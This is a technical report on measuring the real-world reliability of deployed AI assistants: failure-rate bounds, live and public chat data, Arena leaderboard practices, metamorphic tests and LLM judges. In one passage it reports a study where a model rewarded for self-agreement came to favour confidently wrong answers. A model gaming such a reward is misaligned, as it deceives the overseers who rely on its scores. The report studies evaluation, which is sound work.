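Suppose none of the assistant's 200 replies revealed another customer's personal details. If the true rate of such failures is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 200 replies the limit is about 1.5%, so an assistant that handles 10,000 messages a month could pass this test and still cause about 150 privacy breaches a month.

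Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 250 items | 2,100 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
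| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A few hundred items are enough to catch a failure that happens once in a hundred replies, but will probably miss one that happens once in a thousand. A misleading clean result is more likely when failures occur in clusters, because a test can miss a whole cluster.

Testing whether a new version fails less often takes more items than setting an upper bound on one version's failure rate. By Kaur's calculation, an evaluator needs 299 clean items to rule out a 1% failure rate, but about 3,700 items per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

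A clean result also applies only to the kinds of input in the test. The staff questions include no Spanish messages, so adding more like them would not expose a fault that affects only Spanish messages.

With 100,000 replies to a representative sample of messages, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.003%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses about the same rate as its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. It notes that with representative conversations, coverage depends largely on having enough of them and noticing the misbehaviour they contain. At a rate of 0.003%, 100,000 replies would include about three failures, which would be hard to find among the 100 false alarms from a judge that wrongly flagged one sound reply in a thousand. OpenAI has enough traffic to collect such a sample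 quickly, but the insurer, with 10,000 messages a month, would need ten months.

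## Data from real use: whether it is unseen and representative

An insurer that can't wait ten months for its own traffic can test its assistant on other material that people call "live" or "real". Some of this is new questions written by researchers, and some is messages that strangers sent to other chatbots. Only the insurer's own current traffic is strictly live data, and even that can contain old questions and miss some customers.

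### Five kinds of data

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,000 questions, about a sixth of which are replaced at each update. The newest questions stay private for a month. Neel Jain and Khalid Saifullah, who had argued for evaluation on real data the year before, also worked on it. The questions draw on recent mathematics competitions, research abstracts, news articles and public datasets. One task is to correct misspellings that a program has put into a recent abstract, without changing anything else. Another is to put the shuffled sentences of a recent film's plot back in order. Every question has an objectively correct answer, so a program can score the replies.

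*LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects problems from programming contests and records the date of each contest, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems that came out after its training data ends. However, recent test questions do not necessarily represent what people ask chatbots to do. *LiveBench*, for example, includes correcting spelling, which people do ask for, and unscrambling film plots, which few people need.

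*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a published log of a million ChatGPT conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access. A later version runs to July 2025. The log contains what users asked and what the model replied, but no labels for whether the replies were right.

Other researchers have selected small test sets from this log, including WildBench. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes such benchmarks as small sets of difficult prompts that target particular behaviour. The prompts are real, but, as with Arena-Hard, the selection doesn't preserve the proportions in which users sent them.

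Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena, receives new prompts every day. Each vote is a kind of label, but it records a preference, and a visitor may prefer a wrong answer. In *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, Ruder considered the site an uncontaminated test that covered a narrow range of subjects.

| Kind of data | New to the model? | Matches the target distribution? | Labels? |
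|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written questions (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench) | Yes, if newer than its training data, though the format may be familiar | Rarely; the makers choose tasks with checkable answers | Yes |
| Published logs (WildChat) | Only if its training data predates the log's publication | Partly; the requests are real but come from unusual users and are getting old | No |
| Small sets picked from logs (WildBench) | Same as for the full log | Less well than the full log, because they favour hard prompts | None in the log; a rubric or judge has to stand in |
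| Public voting sites (Arena) | Mostly, but some prompts recur | Only for the site's own visitors | Votes between two replies |
| The system's own current traffic | Mostly, but customers repeat questions and paste old text | Yes, for present users and features, minus any excluded traffic | No |

### How long a dated question stays new

The contest dates in LiveCodeBench gave some early evidence of contamination. One of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems from the contest site LeetCode released after August 2023, and GPT-4o's score dropped on problems released from November, its official cutoff. The drop was mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on problems from AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly level. One plausible reason is that programmers post more LeetCode solutions online. White and colleagues cite earlier work on a third site, Codeforces, where models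 did better on older problems that appeared more often on GitHub.

A drop after the cutoff can also have an innocent cause, which is that later contests are harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates the two by using control models whose training data ends after the last problem in the set. These models have no cutoff within the period, so any difference between their scores on older and newer problems comes from the problems themselves. The leak is then estimated as:

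leak effect = (target's older score − target's newer score) − (controls' older score − controls' newer score)

For the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, the result was about 5 points, with an interval from −1 to 12. Because that interval includes zero and the clearest changes came in April and May 2024, before the model's July cutoff, the paper does not claim to have detected a leak. The insurer could mistake a seasonal change for a leak. If storms bring harder claims every winter, the assistant's accuracy will fall on the newest messages whether or not the older ones leaked.

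Rewriting the questions can hide the drop in a model's score after its training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear decline after their cutoffs. A steady score on questions that a model wrote or reworded is therefore poor evidence that the source material never leaked into the training data.

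A benchmark with dated questions also needs someone to keep adding new ones. In July 2026 the latest public release of LiveCodeBench still ended with problems from April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru, so a model with a more recent cutoff may have seen all 1,055 problems. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated, according to its *LiveCodeBench* page, which lists a top score of 90.52%. White and colleagues planned for the upkeep by limiting their leaderboard to 50 models and testing them on about 200 questions a month.

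### Repeated questions and logs that return to training

Customers' new messages can still repeat questions from the model's training data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena sent to models from the AI company Cohere. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January, or 9% when near matches are included. Removing duplicates shrank the collection by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025.

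Arena may have more repetition than a support line, since a visitor can send the same prompt several times to see responses from more models. Some repeats are probably trivial. In the WildChat sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, 3% of conversations consisted of a single greeting. But new messages can also contain substantial old text. A customer may paste in a paragraph of the policy, and people trying out a chatbot like to type in familiar puzzles, such as how many r's are in "strawberry".

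These repeats do little harm in a live sample. If a tenth of the insurer's customers ask something that earlier customers asked, and the assistant has learned the answers, it will get those questions right in deployment too. Removing those questions from the sample would make the estimate less accurate. The assistant needs to be as familiar with the sample as it will be with future messages, which is a weaker condition than never having seen any of it.

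A stored log is no longer unseen once someone has trained the model on it. Suppose a provider fine-tunes its assistant on last year's messages, paired with good replies, and the assistant gets 95% of those messages right but only 76% of new ones. If 10% of next month's messages repeat last year's, its accuracy next month will be 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 76%, or about 78%, whereas a test on last year's log would give 95%.

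Published logs do get used for training. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, note that researchers have used WildChat both to fine-tune models and to derive benchmarks, so a model may have been trained on the same log its test was drawn from. Private logs can also enter training data through consumer accounts and feedback buttons, as described earlier.

Evaluators can reduce the risk that a model has already trained on live data by using only messages that arrived after its training cutoff. Excluding those messages from later training keeps them usable for testing the next model. Both safeguards depend on the provider. The stated cutoff may not cover data the developer added during fine-tuning, and an outside customer usually has only a contract and an account setting to enforce the exclusion.

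Keeping test messages out of training also has a drawback, because the messages the assistant got wrong are the most useful for improving it. The insurer could train on January's messages and test on February's. This is safer than splitting one month's messages at random, because a single storm can produce the same question hundreds of times in a week. A random split would put that question in both the training and test sets, and the test would then overstate how familiar the assistant will be with next month's questions.

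### Training and selective submission at Arena

Arena is the best-documented case of developers having access to the real prompts used to rank their models. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt that Arena sends to the model. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena.

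To find out what such data is worth, the team fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters three times, for the same number of steps. Arena conversations made up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. The team then had GPT-4o compare the model's replies on Arena-Hard with those of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
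| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but knowledge, as measured by MMLU, did not improve. Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, and is weak evidence of how people vote on the site. Singh and colleagues had relied on a published correlation of 98.6% between Arena-Hard results and those votes. But Raju and colleagues found that the two agreed only weakly for leading models, so Arena's objection has some merit.

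Even if the gain carried over to the site, it could be real, because a model that has learned what Arena's visitors ask may serve them better. The score becomes misleading when someone reads it as a measure of quality for other users. The experiment didn't test whether the model also improved on, for example, customers' questions about insurance.

Developers could also test several versions in private and publish only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. When a developer picks the version that scores best, part of its lead over the others is luck, and part comes from real differences between the versions.

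Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

probability that i beats j = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The published scores put these strengths on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. A model 11 points ahead of another wins about 51.6% of the votes between them, leaving out ties, and a model 100 points ahead wins about 64%.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer who can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. One pair of copies isn't enough to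 estimate how large the benefit usually is.

Estimates of the gain from testing several variants differ widely. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper puts it at about 100 points with 10 variants in one place and about 50 points with 20 in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Arena calculated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

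New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but the developer keeps the advantage of having chosen the variant that Arena's visitors like best. Arena regards this selection as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. The chosen variant may not be the best one for a deployer with different users, though. In April 2025, Arena criticised Meta for not making clear that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it had submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response to the paper did not address the unpublished scores.

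Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025 it began marking the score of a model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. It also now keeps a public list of retired models. But its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. The policy also provides for sharing conversation data with them to help improve their models. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on the number of variants and for publication of every score.

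### Whose messages are in the log

A log represents the people who wrote it. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among people who used either service on ten days or fewer, the subjects differed sharply:

| Subject | Share in Copilot | Share in WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
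| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Overall, WildChat's users most resembled the heaviest users of Copilot. The later part of WildChat contains large batches of prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation, which look more like they came from programs than from people chatting. Another public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, differs from both WildChat and the Copilot data. *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat.

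WildChat can still be useful despite these limits, and a later section covers how well it predicts failures in ChatGPT. But Sheahan and Carroll found its predictions weakest for agentic behaviour, where a model uses tools or works through many steps. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages.

The insurer's traffic comes from the right people, but the insurer may not be allowed to use all of it. Some customers will refuse to let staff read their messages, and a contract may exclude messages that come through a broker. Similarly, OpenAI's published statistics on how people use ChatGPT leave out business and education accounts, as well as consumer users who opted out of having their messages used for training.

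People who opt out may well ask about different things, such as an illness or a divorce. The insurer can often count their messages even if it can't read them, so it can put a limit on the uncertainty they add to overall accuracy. If they make up 15% of traffic, that uncertainty is at most 15 points, by the same reasoning as for the missing Spanish questions.

A complete log still gives more weight to people who write more. Suppose brokers are 5% of the assistant's users but send 40% of its messages, and the assistant answers 90% of their messages correctly but only 67% of everyone else's. Its accuracy is about 76% across all messages, but about 68% for the average user. The insurer should use the first figure to estimate how many wrong answers it will have to correct, and the second to judge how well the assistant serves a typical customer.

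### Users who stop asking

Traffic also depends on how well the system has worked. If an earlier chatbot handled disputed claims badly, customers with disputes may phone instead. The chatbot's log would then contain few disputes, and a new assistant could score well on it without being able to handle them.

Hicke and Tomlinson did not test this explanation, but some of their figures fit it. They had GPT-4o-mini sort conversations into nine kinds of task and judge whether the user's task had been completed. Among WildChat's occasional users, the completion rate was lowest for finding websites (62.4%), open-ended discovery (70.0%) and creating images (83.4%), and highest for generating text (94.4%). Over time, Copilot's most active users devoted a smaller share of their conversations to each of the three low-scoring categories and a larger share to generating text.

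This evidence is only suggestive, because the completion rates and the changes come from different services and the measure of completion is weak. Two people who checked a sample agreed on only 62% of it, and GPT-4o-mini tended to mark a conversation as incomplete when the user had no definite task. That tendency alone might explain the low completion rate for open-ended discovery. The changes within individual users were also small.

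There is stronger evidence that people settle into habits. Copilot users covered 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. Frequent users completed more tasks, and their early conversations already differed from those of other users. They may have stayed because they got good results early, though they may also write clearer requests. Either way, a log contains many messages from people the system suits and few from those who gave up on it.

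More messages from the same channel would not correct this. The insurer could instead sample telephone calls and emails to find out what customers ask when they avoid the assistant, and add those questions to its test. Staff have already answered these questions, so some would come with labels.

### Drift and new features

The overall mix of requests can change quickly as new users arrive, even if individual habits change slowly. Between April and September 2024, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot conversations, while more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2% and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson traced most of the change to newcomers, who behaved differently from earlier users from the start.

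If the insurer's share of complicated messages rose by 13.2 percentage points, the amount by which Copilot's share of simple questions fell, the assistant's expected accuracy would drop from 76% to about 72%, even if the assistant didn't change. Because the mix of messages can shift, the insurer has to date its estimate from live data and repeat it.

What people use ChatGPT for has changed as well. In about a year, writing fell from 36% to 24% of usage and technical help from 12% to 5%, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025). Total usage was growing rapidly, so the smaller share for writing doesn't mean that fewer people asked for help with it.

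Changes to the service can shift the mix of prompts further. Chinese prompts rose from 5–7% of Arena's traffic in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that these prompts tend to be longer and harder, and that more of them involve coding. Arena also had to correct for two new biases in the votes, towards the reply on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat.

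Drift makes it risky to compare scores from different periods. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, and halfway through they shifted the mix from mostly one kind to mostly the other. When they retired one model at the halfway point, the final ranking of all four changed, because that model's results came only from the earlier mix. The insurer would have the same problem if it compared a new assistant's accuracy in January with the old one's accuracy the previous summer. It could avoid this by giving both assistants the same recent messages.

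A new feature can bring requests that don't appear in earlier logs. Multimedia requests to ChatGPT spiked after OpenAI introduced new image-generation tools in 2025 (eDiscovery Today, *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). In October 2026, Arena let users connect its agents to their email, calendars and files, so they could give the agents tasks that weren't possible there before (Arena, *Product Changelog*). If the insurer lets customers send photographs of damage, testing the assistant on old messages won't measure how well it reads those photographs. Staff would have to collect and label test photographs until customers begin to send their own.

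## Scoring unlabelled text by changing it and comparing

Customers' messages arrive without labels, so the insurer can't score the assistant's replies to them the way it scored replies to staff questions. An invariance test can still catch some mistakes. If the assistant tells one customer that a burst pipe is covered, and tells another who asked the same question in different words that it isn't, at least one answer is wrong, and the insurer can detect the mistake without knowing which.

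Jain and colleagues describe a general procedure:

1. Take any collection of text.
2. Apply a fixed change to each passage x to make a second version, x′.
3. Run the model on both versions.
4. Measure the difference between the two outputs.
5. Combine the differences, usually by averaging them.

As a formula, this is

score = A{ M(f(x), f(x′)) for all pairs (x, x′) }

Here f(x) is the model's output for x, M measures the difference between two outputs, and A combines the results. The output can be a written reply or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Whether a high score is good depends on the change. The output should differ when the change reverses a fact, but not when it only alters the spacing.

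### The negation test

The main example tests knowledge by turning true sentences into false ones. A program finds the first "is", "was" or "were" in a sentence and puts "not" after it, unless the sentence already has a negation. "April is the fourth month of the year" becomes "April is not the fourth month of the year", and the rest of the sentence stays the same. A model that has learned the calendar should assign the second version a lower probability.

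Perplexity measures this surprise. A language model gives a probability to each token (word or word piece) of a text, based on the tokens before it. For a text of k tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₖ,

log perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) ÷ k

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between ten equally likely tokens. The sensitivity score is the average increase over all the sentences:

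sensitivity score = average of [log perplexity(x′) − log perplexity(x)]

Suppose a model has a log perplexity of 2.0 on the original April sentence and 2.3 on the negated one, which means its perplexity rises from about 7.4 to about 10. The sentence contributes the difference in log perplexity, 0.3, to the average. The contribution would be negative if the false version had the lower perplexity.

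Some of that 0.3 may be unrelated to April, because a model can give "not" a low probability wherever it appears. Jain and colleagues therefore inserted "not" into sentences from a collection of books, where a statement such as "she was tired" is neither true nor false in general. They averaged the absolute size of the changes, since there was no reason to expect a rise or a fall. If that average is 0.1 for the model in the example, the corrected score for the April sentence is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

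### Four other tests

The profanity test adds swear words to the end of an ordinary sentence and checks whether the model's continuation contains a word from a public list of obscenities. The score is the share of continuations with such a word, minus the share of prompts that already had one. The test can run on the written reply alone, but it misses insults that use polite words.

To test whether a model uses distant context, Jain and colleagues took three consecutive sentences and replaced the first two with random ones. They compared the model's predictions for each token of the third sentence before and after the replacement, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities are from their average and is zero if they are identical. A high score means the earlier sentences affected the predictions.

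The word-order test swaps two random words in a sentence and compares the predictions for the next token. Again, a model should react.

The broken-token test changes how text is split into tokens, which shouldn't change the model's output. Models normally split text by fixed rules. The test instead cuts the text every five characters and converts each piece separately, so the model receives different tokens that spell exactly the same text. The output changed less in models trained on more text. It changed far more in the OPT models, which were trained on only 180 billion tokens, than in the rest.

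### How the scores compared with labelled tests

For the negation test, Jain and colleagues used 1,000 opening sentences from Wikipedia and compared each model's sensitivity score with its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They inspected 100 of the altered sentences and found that they were grammatical and contradicted the originals. Models with higher sensitivity scores generally did better on TriviaQA, and the correction for "not" strengthened this relationship, especially for models trained further to follow instructions.

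Two models didn't fit the pattern. Cohere's command model did well on TriviaQA but had a low sensitivity score, while OpenAI's small text-ada-001 did poorly but had a high one. To find out why, the team put "not" into the TriviaQA questions themselves. The Cohere model answered "Fish" both when asked what type of creature a sterlet is and when asked what type it is not. Text-ada-001 often changed its answers, and replied to the second question that a sterlet is not a creature.

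Jain and colleagues attribute the mismatch to TriviaQA. Its questions are short and nearly uniform, so a model can score well by associating "sterlet" with "fish" without parsing the sentence properly. This is a good explanation for the Cohere model, where the unlabelled test revealed a weakness that the labelled one missed. Text-ada-001 is more of a problem for the negation test, which was meant to measure knowledge. The model has little knowledge but scored high because it is very sensitive to "not".

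The evidence for the other tests is weaker. Models whose predictions depended more on distant context also did better on LAMBADA, where the model needs the whole passage to guess its last word. The profanity scores closely followed those of Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. There was no labelled set for word order, so the team compared the word-order score with its own context score, which shows that the two tests agree but not that either is right.

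### What stands between these tests and live data

Jain and colleagues proposed using the tests for live monitoring but ran them only on Wikipedia, which was not new to the models. The negation test also depends on nearly all the sentences being true, which is the case for Wikipedia but not for most traffic.

Suppose a share t of the sentences in a text are true and the rest are false, and that a well-informed model reacts to "not" by an amount d, upwards for true sentences and downwards for false ones. Its score is then

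t × d − (1 − t) × d = (2t − 1) × d

If three quarters of the sentences are true, the score is half what it would be on Wikipedia, and if half are true, it is zero, however much the model knows. The test works even less well on customers' messages, because most are questions or reports of private events, such as "my car is in the garage", that nobody expects the assistant to know about. The insurer could run the negation test on its policy documents, which it knows to be true, but that would measure whether the assistant is familiar with the policies, not whether it answers customers correctly.

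A model's general confidence also affects the score. A model with low entropy, meaning it concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens, may shift its predictions less however the text is changed. LLaMA had the lowest entropy of the models tested, which may partly explain its lower scores. Jain and colleagues left open how to correct for this.

They also left open the effect of memorisation. A model that has memorised the April sentence will assign a low probability to any inserted word, so it could get a high score without understanding the negation. Testing on the latest news, as they suggest, should avoid this for word order and context, but it undermines the test of knowledge. A model's training data can't show whether a minister resigned yesterday, so its response to "not" would show only how plausible it rates the resignation.

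The models were from 2023 or earlier, and the open ones had at most about 7 billion parameters. At the time, OpenAI and Cohere gave outsiders enough information to calculate perplexity. An insurer that rents a commercial assistant today may get only the text of its replies, in which case it could run the profanity test but not the other four.

The broken-token test is also less informative than it used to be. Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance across 20 benchmarks when the text was split into tokens at random. Splitting text into single characters improved some string-manipulation tasks by up to 14%, so a change in output isn't necessarily a fault. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that robustness varies widely between languages and doesn't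 simply increase with model strength. The insurer would therefore learn little about robustness for its Spanish-speaking customers from a good result in English.

### Later tests compare answers

Most later tests compare written answers, so they work without access to probabilities. Software engineers call the approach metamorphic testing. The tester states how the outputs for two related inputs should be related, and counts violations. If a customer rewords a question about a burst pipe, the assistant's verdict should stay the same. If the customer instead says the pipe had been dripping for a year, and the policy excludes gradual damage, the verdict should change.

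Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such rules from the literature and ran 36 of them about 560,000 times on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. They used labelled datasets, which the tests don't need, so that they could see what the tests missed:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
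| Test passed | 53% | 27% |
| Test failed | 11% | 10% |

The tests flagged only about 10 of every 37 wrong answers. On questions about a given passage, the task closest to the insurer's, they flagged about one in eight. In the 11% of cases where the test failed although the original answer was right, the model had probably answered the altered input wrongly, a fault that a labelled set would have missed.

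Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 failures by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the text too much or too little, such as a simulated typing error that turned "capital" into "apitpul". *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind the study, reports that the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task.

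In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked their rewordings more carefully, discarding any paraphrase that failed two automatic checks of its meaning. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample asked exactly the same thing. They tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, with settings that removed random variation in the answers. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but for some models, up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, and up to 47% of sets of paraphrases received conflicting answers. The switches in each direction largely cancelled out, so a benchmark score can be stable even when the answer a particular customer gets depends on the wording.

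### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Contradictions put a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose the insurer rewords 1,000 customer messages and the assistant contradicts itself on 200 of them. At least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 200 of the 2,000 answers, or 10%, are wrong. In general,

error rate ≥ share of contradictory pairs ÷ 2

If only 62% of the apparent contradictions were real, as in the sample Cho and colleagues checked, the limit would fall to about 6%.

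There is no matching upper limit on the number of wrong answers. If the assistant's accuracy is 76%, as the insurer estimated from its reweighted results, 480 of the 2,000 answers are wrong. If each of the 200 contradictory pairs contains one wrong answer, the other 280 are in 140 consistent pairs where both answers are wrong. The insurer couldn't tell which of the 800 consistent pairs those were.

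Consistent models could still tend to be more accurate. The best evidence on this comes from forecasting, where nobody can know the right answers in advance. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) asked models for the probabilities of logically related events that would be settled after the models' training data ended. One check was whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equalled the probability of both. The results of some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, correlated above 0.9 with the forecasters' accuracy once the events were settled, though other checks predicted accuracy poorly. Adjusting the forecasts to make them consistent did not make them more accurate, which suggests that good forecasters tend to be consistent but that consistency isn't what makes their forecasts good.

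The relationship between consistency and accuracy can even reverse among ordinary question-answering models. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. More consistent models tended to be more accurate among those with more than 15 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79), but less accurate among smaller models (−0.51).

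Researchers can apply the same idea to single answers to find the ones most likely to be wrong. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the answers shifted.

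Across 16 models, a right answer was more stable than a wrong one in 92% of pairs on arithmetic word problems, 82% on hard factual questions and 60% on school statistics. Chance would be 50%. Stability is therefore useful for ranking answers on some subjects, but it isn't an estimate of accuracy. When Wu and colleagues treated the stability score as the probability that an answer was right, it was off by an average of 7 points on the arithmetic and 34 on the statistics. The insurer couldn't find out which of these cases its own traffic resembled without labelling some of it.

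### Models that are consistently wrong

Consistent answers aren't necessarily correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every version of a question. Six of the models that Lunardi and colleagues tested averaged 24% on questions with four options, about what guessing would give. Their scores were also almost identical to one another on every benchmark, as they would be if each model always chose the same option, which would let it pass any paraphrase test.

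Capable models have a subtler version of this problem. If the insurer's assistant learned from an old policy that flood damage is covered, it will give that answer however the customer phrases the question. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang and Gondara, 2026) measured how common such errors are on four sets of financial questions, using models from two leading families. Of all the wrong answers, 60% scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for consistency, and in 77.7% of these the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. So about 47% of all the errors (0.60 × 77.7%) would have produced no disagreement.

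This problem may account for a larger share of errors as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models of different sizes each question up to 16 times. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but the number of errors they repeated every time stayed level or rose slightly. A leading detector based on disagreement between answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54, near or below chance, when the errors were repeated.

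Choosing the most consistent model could backfire. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produce examples and explanations and then judge whether their own work met the original instructions. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after controlling for their scores on medical exam questions. The association may not hold elsewhere, because the study used only ten models and a selected set of mistakes. Part of it could also come from a tendency to approve whatever the model is shown. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about it.

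A developer who trains an assistant to be consistent also can no longer use its consistency as independent evidence of quality. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model when its answers to the same mathematics problem agreed. At first it improved almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, but the reward could eventually favour answers that were confidently wrong.

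*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) instead estimates accuracy on unlabelled traffic from how the model's uncertainty rises and falls as it writes a reply. A small predictor learns which patterns go with good replies, but it needs labelled replies to learn from. Cho and colleagues suggest using failed metamorphic tests to decide which inputs people should label first. The insurer could find faults efficiently this way, but it would also need to label a random sample of the messages that passed, because the wrong answer about flood damage would pass the tests.

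## Judges, user signals and small labelled samples

Catching the wrong answer about flood damage requires comparing it with the policy. A claims handler who spent ten minutes on each reply would need almost 1,700 hours to check the insurer's 10,000 messages a month. A judge, a language model that grades another model's replies, can read all of them cheaply, and customers' reactions cost even less to collect. But the judge's grades and the customers' reactions both contain errors that only people's labels can reveal, so the insurer still has to label some replies, though far fewer than 10,000.

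### Writing and checking a judge

A judge follows a grading prompt. The insurer's might contain the customer's message, the relevant policy wording and the assistant's reply, with an instruction to mark the reply right or wrong. The prompt needs a definition of "wrong" that two claims handlers would apply the same way. For instance, a reply could count as wrong if it contradicts the policy or omits a condition that would change what the customer does next. Having the judge quote the clause behind each verdict also helps a handler spot a bad verdict quickly.

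Asking a judge to choose between two verdicts often works better than asking for a mark out of ten. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 scored replies on a ten-point scale, but its marks separated them into only three groups when compared with people's scores. A judge can also pick the better of two replies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes that this can reveal differences that single grades miss. However, it gives a preference rather than an error rate.

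The insurer then has to find out how often the judge is wrong. Two claims handlers label a random sample of live replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settle their disagreements. The insurer uses some of these replies to improve the prompt and the rest to measure the judge, since a prompt that someone has adjusted to fit particular replies will look too good on them. Suppose the second group has 250 replies:

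| | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reply | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Right reply | 19 | 171 | 190 |

The judge catches 80% of the wrong replies and wrongly flags 10% of the right ones. It agrees with the handlers on 219 of the 250 replies (87.6%).

These rates hold only for this judge, so the insurer has to freeze its prompt, model version and settings. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that absolute grades are likely to shift if the judge model changes. If a provider updates the judge model in March, the assistant may seem to improve that month. Running the new judge on the same 250 replies would show how much of the change came from the judge.

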